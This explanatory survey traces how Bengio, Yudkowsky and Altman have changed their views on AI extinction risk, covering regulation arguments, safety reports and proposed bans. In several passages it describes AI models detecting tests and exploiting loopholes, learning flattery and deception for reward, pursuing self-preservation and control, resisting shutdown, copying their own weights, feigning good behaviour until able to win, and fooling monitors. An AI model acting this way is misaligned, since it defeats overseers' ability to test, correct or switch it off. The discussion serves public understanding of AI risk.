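He had explained his reasoning in 2023 with a story about two physicists. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and that the conservative response was to play down the possibility. Leo Szilard thought the conservative response was to assume it would happen and take precautions. Bengio thought AI researchers needed both kinds of caution. Like Fermi, they should avoid claims they couldn't support, but like Szilard, they should take precautions without waiting for proof, because by the time proof came the damage might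 be irreversible.

For example, suppose a safety law would halve the chance that AI kills all eight billion people, but would also delay new medicines, causing a million deaths. If the chance of extinction is 20%, the law saves 800 million lives on average. If it is 1%, the law still saves 40 million. The law is worth passing if the chance is anything above 0.025%, so a government doesn't need to know whether Bengio's figure should have been 20%, 10% or 1%. Jensen Huang's complaint that such numbers are unscientific is a weaker objection here than it is to Hinton's 10%.

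A low enough estimate would still change the decision. The estimate of less than 0.01% that TechRadar attributed to Yann LeCun is below the threshold in this example, so someone who accepted it would reject the law. Bengio answered in the FAQ that an uncertain scenario isn't necessarily unlikely. He thought that when a danger seems broadly plausible but its details are unclear, the sensible response is to study the details.

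### Whether precaution forbids too much

A rule against accepting a 1% chance of disaster would forbid nearly every option. Governments might monitor every computer in the world to stop anyone building a dangerous AI, but that could easily carry a 1% chance of permanent dictatorship, which Bengio would also call catastrophic. He estimates that doing nothing carries more than a 1% chance of disaster, so the rule would forbid both options and couldn't help anyone choose between them.

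Bengio included this objection in the FAQ, where an imagined critic worries that fear of extinction will lead to a "Big Brother society". He replied that protecting democracy is part of reducing the risk, because authoritarian governments lack the checks that would catch their mistakes. This is a good reason to prefer democratic precautions, but even those carry some risk. In 2023 he told TIME that he couldn't bring the risks to zero, but that if he could reduce them by a factor of ten, it was worth doing.

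That principle is easier to defend than a fixed limit of 1%, because it involves comparing the available options and looking for large reductions in risk without too much harm. A 1% risk can justify a precaution that does little harm, but the size of the estimate matters when the precaution would do a lot. Suppose that instead of a law that leads to a million deaths, governments consider a long ban on advanced AI that also halves the risk but leads to 100 million deaths by delaying cures. If the risk is 20%, the ban saves 800 million lives on average and is worth it, but if the risk is 1%, it saves only 40 million and isn't, unless one also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent.

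Most of what Bengio asked for in 2023 would have required fairly little sacrifice. He wanted limits on access to apply only to superhuman systems that nobody had shown to be safe, and he wanted to speed up specialised AI for socially useful purposes. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview from autumn 2023, he compared regulation to an insurance policy.

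His later proposals could delay AI's benefits more. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, on 23 September 2026, he said that developers should have to demonstrate to independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. He also said that the companies had no convincing technical solutions to the catastrophic risks they admitted. If so, their most powerful systems couldn't pass such a test, and his licensing scheme would amount to a ban on those systems until somebody found a solution. The objection applies here, since nobody knows how long the ban would last or how large the delayed benefits would be. Bengio had accepted some delay in the FAQ, where he wrote that slowing down "may be a good thing" because it gives society time to adapt.

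### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, after an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, Bengio agreed to chair a scientific assessment of advanced AI for governments. He had wanted something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research for politicians without doing its own. The assessment makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers.

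The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition, treated loss of control as a hypothetical future scenario that would require abilities well beyond those of existing systems. Experts' opinions on its likelihood ranged from implausible to likely. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that current systems still lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It had also become more common for models to detect when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers might miss a dangerous ability before release.

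The danger also depends on where people use an AI. Bengio and colleagues listed the importance of the systems it works with, the resources it can reach and the actions it has permission to take. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing might be able to copy itself, while a customer service chatbot could not. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk remained uncertain. They called the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in useless rules and waiting may leave society exposed.

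Bengio sounded much more alarmed at the Security Council seven months later, when he called the dangers "real and imminent". The contrast isn't good evidence that he had changed his mind. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it leaves out the rogue-agent incidents he described to the Council. It also went through many reviewers and carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the chair's views.

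### LawZero and Scientist AI

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation, in June 2025 with about $30 million. RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) reported that Canada and Germany awarded LawZero another 300 million Canadian dollars (216 million US dollars) in September 2026. Bengio told Wiblin that he spent all his time on the research and on policy.

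The research starts from his explanation of why AI agents misbehave, which he set out in a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* Companies first train a model to imitate human writing. People write in pursuit of goals, so the model picks up patterns of behaviour that serve those goals, including self-preservation. The companies then train it by trial and error, strengthening whatever behaviour earns a reward. If human raters give the reward, flattery and deception can earn it as well as honesty can. Like Hinton, Bengio thought that such a system may adopt gaining control as a subgoal, along with staying in operation. He concluded that such behaviour could become more severe as models improve, unless developers change how they train them.

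His alternative, Scientist AI, would learn to judge what is true instead of what a person would say or like to hear. It could use much the same text and the same kind of neural network as existing models. Before training, engineers would separate established facts, such as mathematical proofs and scientific measurements, from statements that people had merely made. The model would have to explain why people made those statements. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they hold a false belief. For any claim a user entered, the model would give the probability that it was true and a measure of how reliable that probability was. Wiblin compared such a model to a weather forecast, which has no preference for sun or rain.

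LawZero plans to use its predictor first as a guardrail. Before an ordinary AI agent acted, a monitor would use the predictor to estimate how likely the action was to cause harm, and could block the action. Bengio hopes to turn the predictor itself into an agent later, by using it to identify which action would probably achieve the user's goal while remaining safe.

In 2023, Bengio was already "quite confident" that people could build a safe superhuman oracle, an AI that only answers questions. But he warned that a programmer could easily turn it into a potentially dangerous agent by writing a wrapper that asks the oracle what to do and then does it. He now thinks that a modified form of training would give the agent the same guarantees as the predictor. He hadn't published the mathematics when he spoke to Wiblin, so other researchers couldn't yet check it.

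Even if the mathematics is right, the project may come too late. Training a frontier model would cost billions of dollars, far more than LawZero has. Fine-tuning somebody else's model would be much cheaper, but it would lose the guarantees. Listeners who commented on the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum also doubted that a truthful predictor could compete with systems trained directly to act. One expected many people to ask the predictor how to build a superintelligence without asking whether that was safe.

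### More hope for the technology, less for the companies

In January 2026 Bengio said that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. In *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), he recalled feeling "desperate" three years earlier, when he had no idea how to solve the problem, but said he was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. He had already described a goal-free AI in the FAQ, where he added that nobody knew how to achieve it reliably. He told Wiblin that his recent optimism came mostly from about eight months of mathematical work on the conditions under which such an AI would be safe.

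His confidence covers what an AI would do on its own, but not how people would use it. In the same interview he said that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was probably more likely than loss of control, because he now saw a way to avoid losing control. He already feared such a dictatorship in 2023, when he told Obsolete that an authoritarian world government might use AI to watch everyone, but he ranked it lower then.

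The 2023 formula can be used to estimate how much a technical solution would achieve by itself. Scientist AI is meant to reduce PC, the chance that someone creates a misaligned AI, but does little about PB, the chance that someone deliberately uses AI for something catastrophic. With the illustrative values used earlier, reducing PC from 0.3 to zero lowers the total risk from 20% to 12%. A trustworthy AI might lower the risk further by strengthening society's defences, but only if people used it.

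In September 2026 Bengio told the news agency AFP that the AI companies had a reason for saying that AI was "going too fast, that we're losing control". Headlines quoted him as saying "we're losing control", but he was endorsing the companies' warning rather than announcing a new estimate. He called the destruction of humanity "an extreme" and said that even an attack that shut down a banking system would be very serious. A week later he told the Security Council that he was confident people could create AI that "demonstrably remains under our control".

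He had, however, become harsher about the companies. In 2023 he told Obsolete it was lucky that the leaders of many frontier laboratories were aware of the major risks. In a June 2025 Financial Times interview quoted by Fortune (2025), he said their race pushed them towards capability without enough emphasis on safety research. In April 2026 he still attributed their neglect of alternatives such as his to fierce competition rather than bad will. At the Security Council he rejected the idea that competition left them no choice. He said the race was "not a law of nature" and that companies that claimed they would slow down if they could were able to do so.

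Bengio thought governments should step in but doubted they would do so in time. In *Yoshua Bengio*, a 2026 profile for Canada's Public Policy Forum, Hampson quotes Bengio's hope for a "Goldilocks accident", large enough to wake people up but too small to seriously harm infrastructure or institutions. Bengio feared the danger would instead grow so gradually that people got used to it. He opened his speech to the Council by describing the year's incidents as "a moment of global awakening". Two months later, he was still warning of a race in the CBS News interview *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

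## Eliezer Yudkowsky: near-certainty reached before ChatGPT

Eliezer Yudkowsky had lost hope well before ChatGPT's release, unlike Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both changed their minds about AI in the months after it. In September 2021, fourteen months before the release, he told a group of mostly anonymous guests in an online chat that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded, published the transcript that November. His view of the technology has hardly changed since, and he has mainly revised what he thinks people should do about it.

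### From speeding AI up to fearing it

Yudkowsky at first wanted to bring about superintelligence sooner, which was the aim of the institute when he helped found it in 2000. A reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes his reasoning from about 2001. He feared that nanotechnology would end in "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything, and hoped that a superintelligence would arrive in time to prevent it.

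He soon decided that a superintelligence wouldn't automatically be kind, and the institute began working on how to make it kind. At first he wanted a machine that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Such a machine could safely run the world even if no one could overrule it. By the mid-2010s he favoured a more modest design, an AI that carries out limited tasks and lets people correct it or switch it off.

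Even designing an off switch proved hard. Suppose a robot values fetching coffee at 10 points and being off at 0. It will stop people from pressing its switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. If the designers raise the value of being off to 20, the robot will try to get people to press the switch. If they set both values at 10, it will neither resist shutdown nor seek it, but it will have no reason to keep the switch working. MIRI's researchers looked for a formula that avoided all these results. Yudkowsky wrote that they "tried and failed" in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons for pessimism that he first published in June 2022.

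### Why he lost hope

One reason was the failed research, and another was the speed of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Its successor, AlphaZero, studied no human games, and by Yudkowsky's account it surpassed human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He concluded that AI wouldn't stop or even pause at the human level.

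The simplicity of these systems also bothered him. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had argued that an AI could become powerful very quickly by improving its own code, but by 2021 he thought it might not need to. He told the chat that it had been "very unpleasantly surprising" how little complexity a general system required and how fast such systems improved with more computing power. His one possible consolation was that AI might stay near the human level for a while before it began to improve itself, but he wasn't sure this would help.

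Yudkowsky was also pessimistic because of the conduct of the people involved. AI researchers earn status and higher salaries by publishing, and he thought every publication shortened the time left before somebody built AGI. He expected that once one company had a dangerous system, others would have it within months or a couple of years, through theft or their own work. He said most safety research consisted of projects that people chose because they knew the projects would succeed and could publish the result, and that more money would only produce more of the same. He credited Paul Christiano with trying to have foundational ideas, but thought those ideas were all wrong.

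On 1 April 2022 he published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. Although the title was a joke, his pessimism was sincere. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the same forum, summarises him as claiming that humanity was very likely doomed because nobody had a plausible plan for alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend), and that people should do whatever most improved the log odds of survival.

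If *p* is the chance of survival, the log odds are

log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Each doubling of the odds adds 1 to this number, or one bit. Moving from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit, and so does moving from 50% to 67%, although the first raises the chance of saving the world by one in a thousand and the second by one in six. Yudkowsky wanted people to count both as equal achievements, so that they would keep working when success was very unlikely. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* quotes his example of doubling the chance from "approximately 0%" to "still approximately 0%".

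In *AGI Ruin*, published two months later, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AGI that did something powerful enough to protect the world, as long as it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought that even this was far out of reach. He therefore had little room to become more pessimistic when ChatGPT came out that November.

### The argument in three steps

**Training doesn't reliably instil the intended goal.** Developers adjust a network until its behaviour scores well, but many goals can produce the same good behaviour. As Bengio pointed out, both flattery and honesty can earn high ratings, and developers can't tell from the ratings alone which goal a model has learned.

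Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. For hundreds of thousands of generations, natural selection favoured traits that led to more descendants. Yet people didn't come to value having descendants above everything else, and they used contraception once they were clever enough to invent it.

He also thinks training corrects beliefs much better than goals. Training corrects a model's false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but a model with the wrong goal can behave perfectly throughout training and so keep that goal. As the model becomes more capable, its abilities carry over to new situations, though its good behaviour may not.

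**A superintelligence with other goals has reason to remove people.** Hinton's worry about subgoals applies here, since control helps with almost any goal. People use land, energy and materials that the machine could use, and they might switch it off or build a rival. The machine needn't hate anyone. *AGI Ruin* gives the example of an AI that only wants to make paperclips and would use people for their atoms.

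This step also requires that the machine would win. In Yudkowsky's standard scenario, an AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, then persuades or bribes somebody to mix the proteins, which produces the first parts of a microscopic factory. He doesn't insist on the details. He argues that people can't foresee the methods of something much cleverer than they are, just as a medieval scholar shown the design of an air conditioner couldn't work out why the air comes out cold.

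**There is no second try.** Engineers usually learn by failing, but if developers got a strong system wrong, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. They can experiment safely on weak systems, but a weak system has no real opportunity to take over, so developers can't learn from it what a strong system would do with that opportunity. A system that understood it couldn't yet take over would behave well until it was sure of winning.

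Yudkowsky claims that people won't learn how to align a superintelligence before they need to, not that alignment is impossible. He wrote that if a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months.

The argument also assumes that superintelligence is coming fairly soon, and progress since 2022 has made that much easier to believe. That progress is most relevant to the first of the three steps, because researchers can now observe what training does to very capable models, including those behind the rogue-agent incidents of 2026. It provides little evidence about the second step, which concerns a machine far stronger than any that exists. It is somewhat relevant to the third, since a gradual rise in ability gives developers more practice before the attempt that must succeed.

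A three-step argument justifies near-certainty only if every step is very strong. If each step is 90% likely given the ones before, the conclusion is only 73% likely. To reach 95%, each step must be more than 98% likely. Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of calculation and calls it the multiple-stage fallacy, because a critic can divide almost any claim into many stages, give each a modest probability and end up with a very low probability for the whole. People who do this tend to forget that the later stages are much more likely once the early ones have happened. This is a fair warning against careless multiplication, but it doesn't show that each of his own three steps is close to certain.

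### The call for a ban

Yudkowsky's first comments after ChatGPT were more about the money it attracted than about the chatbot. Bankless' *Full Transcript* of an early 2023 podcast quotes him as saying that "this thing alone cannot end the world", but he added that some of the vast sums going into AI would probably accomplish something. He viewed GPT-4 the same way. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an interview from that spring, Patel suggested that a moratorium might look like crying wolf because existing systems weren't yet dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that nobody was saying they were.

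On 29 March 2023 TIME published Yudkowsky's essay calling for a halt. An open letter that week had asked laboratories to pause training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. He refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. He argued that making superhuman AI safe enough not to kill everyone could easily take thirty years. He expected that if anyone built it under the conditions at the time, "literally everyone on Earth will die".

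He proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold and cap the computing power used to train any model, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. They would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers thought he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to join. He denied this in a note two days later, saying he meant conventional strikes, which countries should carry out even if the data centre's owner threatened nuclear retaliation.

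This was a change from 2021. In the September chat, someone asked whether it was hopeless to stir up public fear of AI research. "What does it buy us?" Yudkowsky replied. He guessed at a delay of three months, or perhaps two years, and worried that politicians would turn the fear into a race to build AGI first. He also said that Earth was never going to shut down its computing industry. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that restraint by the leading companies would only postpone the end unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. Nine months later he was demanding roughly that kind of worldwide stop.

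He gave one reason in the essay. Friends had told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing about the danger, said that maybe nobody should build AGI. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because it was a saner response than he had heard from the industry in twenty years. But in his note of 31 March he wrote that he didn't expect governments to adopt the proposal, and added, "I expect that we all die."

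MIRI also changed course, announcing in its 2024 strategy update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. In 2025 Yudkowsky and five others wrote a new introduction to AI risk, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). It argued, much as he had in 2022, that AI would surpass people, pursue the wrong goals and kill everyone. But its last point was that governments could avert the catastrophe with a sufficiently aggressive response, though it left open whether they would.

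*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, came out that September. The book makes a conditional prediction that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, and they wrote it to persuade people not to build one. Soares told Bateman, who hosts a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, that the world needed a binding international freeze on most advanced AI research. The book proposes making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced chips without oversight.

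The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes Yudkowsky telling the New York Times that he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down. Anything less, he said, would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

Public attention therefore seems to have persuaded him that a ban was worth fighting for, which he had doubted in 2021. It is much less clear that he came to think a ban was likely. He has also found a better answer to his own question about what a delay would be for. He now suggests using the time to make people more intelligent, because he doesn't trust people as they are to solve alignment with a clever theory.

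His view of the technology did not change. *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of a panel held that January, reports that he repeated his claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence whose workings nobody understands, everyone dies. Anders Sandberg, another panellist, thought that several imperfect layers of defence might be enough. Their disagreement stems from the third step. Layers of defence help if people can survive a failure and repair the layer that let it through, which Yudkowsky thinks they couldn't.

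### Why he won't give a p(doom)

Yudkowsky appears on many lists of p(doom) estimates, usually next to "over 95%", but he dislikes the question. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his complaint that he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates for AGI at parties, and they then started trading p(doom) instead. He argued that the figure ought to depend on what people do, and that two people with the same figure may have completely different ideas of how the world works. He also said that forcing a vague intuition into a number may damage the intuition, and that most people have had no training in giving probabilities. In practice, he said, people treat the number as "some sort of weird astrological sign" that shows which group a person belongs to.

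He proposed that people ask each other what minimum policy would prevent extinction. This question suits his position better than other people's, since his answer is a worldwide halt whether the risk without one is 90% or 99.9%. Commenters asked whose policy he meant and pointed out that most policies would reduce the risk rather than eliminate it. One found it strange that someone with such confident opinions about an AI takeover should object to giving a probability for it.

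When a commenter blamed "Death With Dignity" for the fashion, Yudkowsky answered that the post was about changes in log odds and never tried to give an absolute number. That is strictly true, but he had written of a chance of survival of "approximately 0%", and readers could reasonably infer that he put the chance of doom near 100%. He has rejected at least one figure as too high, the 99.999% that Hinton attributed to him.

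Soares is more willing to give odds. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that he gives better than even odds that humanity has less than ten years left. This doesn't contradict the 95% on the lists, because it covers only the next ten years. If a superintelligence were 95% likely to kill everyone, a 50% chance of dying from one within ten years would imply a 53% chance that somebody builds it in that time.

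MIRI's timelines for advanced AI seem to have shortened, even if its view of the likely outcome hasn't changed. In 2021 Soares put the odds of AGI by 2070 at about 85%. By 2025 Bensinger and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, said they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

### Whether language models refute him

Critics often say that Yudkowsky's older predictions have failed and that he hasn't noticed. Their best evidence concerns the first step of his argument, where he used to stress how hard it would be to convey human values to a machine, because they are complicated and people can't write them down. In 2022 he still thought these values were "too weird and complicated" to teach an AGI on the first attempt. Yet language models picked up a great deal about human values just by learning to predict text. When asked how to end a patient's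 pain, for example, they won't suggest killing the patient. The critics argue that if this part of the problem was so much easier than he expected, he should be less pessimistic than he was.

He replies that understanding values is different from holding them. A con man has to understand what his victims care about, but that doesn't make him honest. The record largely supports Yudkowsky. In the 2021 chat he predicted that an AI with an accurate picture of people would find manipulating them useful for almost any goal, so he expected it to understand them. The claim in *AGI Ruin* that training corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals implies the same thing.

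The critics still have a point. If a model can judge an outcome about as well as a thoughtful person can, developers can use its judgments to train other systems without anyone having to write human values down. That is progress on a problem Yudkowsky had described as out of reach. He would answer that a judge trained on human ratings inherits the raters' mistakes, and that a much cleverer system may learn to fool the judge. Those are serious worries about getting a machine to adopt a goal, but describing the goal has become easier.

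The models' mostly good behaviour is harder to interpret. Yudkowsky's theory predicts that a dangerous system would also behave well while it was too weak to win. But a model like GPT-4 probably could not keep up a long deception, so its good behaviour is at least weak evidence that training can instil decent habits. It doesn't settle Yudkowsky's original question of whether those habits would survive in a far more capable system.

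If Yudkowsky updated fairly on new evidence, outsiders might not notice. Suppose he put the odds of doom at 99 to 1, then saw evidence twice as likely if he was wrong as if he was right. His odds should fall to 99 to 2, which lowers his probability from 99% to 98%, and he would sound the same as before. Critics therefore can't show from his tone that he has ignored the evidence. Because he won't give a number, he also can't easily show that he has taken it into account.

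One of his predictions from 2021 has held up less well. He told the chat that GPT-3, the language model of the day, "doesn't scale", and that he expected an AGI to look more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that masters games through trial and error. Since then, the most capable general systems have been built from language models. He wasn't entirely wrong, because he seems to have meant that GPT-3 gained little from extra computing power once it was trained. Reasoning models do gain from it, and developers use a good deal of trial and error to train them, in addition to training them to imitate text.

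People still disagree about what friendly models prove. In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, debated Ege Erdil, who doesn't expect full automation until about 2040. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they agreed on more than their host expected, but differed over how well future AIs would treat people and how much it matters that current ones seem pretty nice.

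## Sam Altman: from extinction warnings to reassurance and back to calls for limits

Like Eliezer Yudkowsky, Sam Altman avoids giving a p(doom). Axios's September 2026 list of well-known estimates included a warning from Altman but no number. In March 2023, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would kill everyone, Altman replied that "there's some chance of that" but didn't say how much. His tone has changed far more than Yudkowsky's, from alarm to reassurance and back. Because he gives no numbers, nobody can show that he revised a probability, but his time horizon and emphasis have clearly changed.

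### Early warnings

In February 2015, while running the start-up investor Y Combinator, Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. Much as in Yudkowsky's argument, he thought a superhuman machine might kill everyone without malice. In the second part, which a LessWrong user copied in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts machine intelligence*, he asked governments to regulate the technology. He helped found OpenAI that December.

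In June 2015, Altman told a conference held by Airbnb that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, also reports that Altman would commit perhaps $100 billion to safety research if he were President Obama.

Neither statement is a usable baseline for comparison with Altman's later ones. Taken literally, "probably most likely" means more than 50%, but he was half joking. The essay only ranks AI above other threats, and the greatest of several threats could have a probability of 5% or 50%.

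In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman for the best and worst cases for AI. He said the worst was "lights out for all of us", a danger he had also described in 2015, though in the short term he worried more about accidental misuse. He didn't say that ChatGPT had made the worst case more likely.

The following month he published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which focused less on that outcome than on how OpenAI meant to avoid it. He wrote that some people considered the risks fictitious, but that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". His main precaution was to release models gradually, starting with weak ones, so that users would find the flaws and institutions would have time to adapt. He added that the most advanced developers might at some point need to get independent review before training new systems and agree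 to limit how fast they increased their computing power.

### Licences for the most powerful models

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read out Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity, suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman replied that he expected better jobs to replace those that AI took, and he called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature". Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then said he doubted that unemployment was Altman's worst fear and pointed out that Altman hadn't named it. In his second answer, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", in any of several ways. He didn't mention extinction in either answer, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript.

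He was more definite about regulation. He proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful systems, as PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the agency should be able to put a company out of business by taking away its licence, Altman answered, "Clearly that should be part of what an agency can do." He also wanted safeguards to block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). A model exfiltrates itself when it copies its own weights to computers its owner doesn't control.

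Altman explained the licences by saying that OpenAI had been clear about both the benefits and the dangers. He defended releasing models, arguing that secretly building a very powerful system and "dropping it on the world all at once" would go badly. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before release. Altman said some of the company's biggest critics had acknowledged the progress.

Later that month he wrote an essay on governing superintelligence with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, they wanted strict rules only for systems above a high capability threshold and warned against applying similar standards to much weaker technology. They also suggested that developers could agree to cap the yearly growth in AI's abilities. Altman warned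 most openly in this period, and by the end of May he had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction covered by Bove (2023) in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*.

### AGI sooner, but less important

In December 2024, at a New York Times conference, Altman guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". He said many of the safety concerns that he and others had raised didn't apply to the moment AGI arrived. He expected the economy to grow faster but life to go on mostly as before, with a long period between AGI and superintelligence.

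Altman now expected AGI sooner but thought the danger would come at a later stage. He was relying partly on experience, since hundreds of millions of people had begun using chatbots without the upheaval that many had feared.

Altman had also changed his definition of AGI. *Planning for AGI and beyond* defined it as AI "generally smarter than humans". By May 2025 he was calling AGI a "weakly defined term" and describing it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. Lowering the bar makes AGI arrive earlier and matter less, even if nobody has learned anything new about the technology or society. His prediction that AGI will matter less is therefore weak evidence that he had become less worried about a machine much smarter than people.

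The May 2025 definition comes from *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), his written statement for another Senate hearing, "Winning the AI Race". In it he predicted AGI during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, and contrasted this with Brockman's 2016 testimony that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away. The statement includes a sentence about "new risk areas" and OpenAI's testing, but doesn't mention extinction, loss of control or licences. Most of it is about investment, data centres and the need for American AI to prevail over an authoritarian version.

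His answers to the senators differed even more from what he had said in 2023. When they asked how requiring government approval of models before release would affect the race, he said it would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew (2025). GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* called this a striking reversal, because a licensing agency had been his "number one" recommendation two years earlier. In *Transcript*, Lima-Strong (2025) noted that the other executives at the hearing also urged a hands-off approach.

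Altman said at both hearings that AI's benefits would outweigh its risks, but the scope of the claim grew. In his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he wrote that the benefits of "the tools we have deployed" vastly outweighed the risks. In 2025 he said of AGI that "the good will outweigh the bad by orders of magnitude". The 2023 claim is compatible with almost any estimate of extinction risk, since GPT-4 was never likely to cause extinction.

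Whether the second claim implies a low estimate depends on how he meant it. Suppose a wonderful future is worth +100, extinction is worth −100, and *p* is the chance of extinction. The expected good is 100 × (1 − *p*) and the expected bad is 100 × *p*. "Orders of magnitude" means at least a hundredfold, so

(1 − *p*) / *p* ≥ 100,

which requires *p* to be below about 1%. If extinction is worse than the good future is good, *p* has to be lower still. But Altman may only have been describing the future he thought most likely, in which case he could have believed in a 20% chance of extinction and written the same sentence. It is the closest he has come to revising his probability, and it still doesn't establish that he did.

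A month later he was more reassuring still. In his blog essay *The Gentle Singularity*, quoted in TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct*, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He thought superintelligence was close, but so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He said that after the initial shock, most people had got used to very capable AI. He also acknowledged serious safety problems, and proposed solving alignment first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country had too much control over it.

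OpenAI drew on the same experience that November in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). The company noted that computers had passed the popular version of the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can converse like a person, and that "not much about the world changed".

That is good evidence about how people adapt to chatbots but much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because a chatbot that answers questions can't take control of anything. Altman himself had said that the main dangers would come later, so people's calm reaction in 2025 shouldn't have made him much less worried about those dangers.

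### Takeover by accident

On 17 October 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman discussed a different danger with the economist Tyler Cowen. He said most people who think about AI safety worry that a bad person will use AI to do harm or that a misaligned AI will deliberately take over. He found it "much scarier and more interesting" that AI models might "accidentally take over the world". In his scenario, a large part of humanity talks to one model, the model keeps learning from those conversations, and over time it subtly convinces people of something without anyone having intended it.

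Cowen replied that, as a professor, he found people hard to persuade. But a model wouldn't need to persuade many of its users to have a large effect. Altman said that about 10% of the world, or roughly 800 million people, used ChatGPT each week. If the model changed the mind of one user in a hundred, it would move eight million people in the same direction, whereas thousands of different professors would persuade people of different things, and many of the effects would cancel out.

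Altman changed which risk he emphasized, but he didn't say that a deliberate takeover had become less likely. He cited no new experiment, only a remark that had stuck with him about propaganda working on everyone. But OpenAI had just restricted ChatGPT after it encouraged a small number of vulnerable users in their delusions, and Altman thought that subtler influence on everybody else was the bigger worry.

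In the same conversation he said he wanted OpenAI to be the first big company run by an AI chief executive, and asked how to "accelerate that". He expected people to remain able to supervise even a superintelligence. An AI chief executive that answers to a human board would also have far less power than an AI that rules the world. Still, if companies hand over decisions one at a time because the AI makes better ones, people could lose control without anyone choosing to give it up, much as in his story about persuasion.

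### A shorter horizon

Altman's clearest revision is in his timeline for superintelligence. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, he said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. By the end of 2028, he added, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. He based this on the trajectory of OpenAI's own work. His earlier forecasts were longer:

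| When | Forecast | Date implied | Time away |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI better than experts in most fields, "conceivable" within ten years | By 2033 | 10 years |
| September 2024 | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | Late 2032, if "a few" means three | 8 years |
| May 2025 | AGI, with confidence | By January 2029 | Under 4 years |
| February 2026 | Early superintelligence, possible | By the end of 2028 | Under 3 years |

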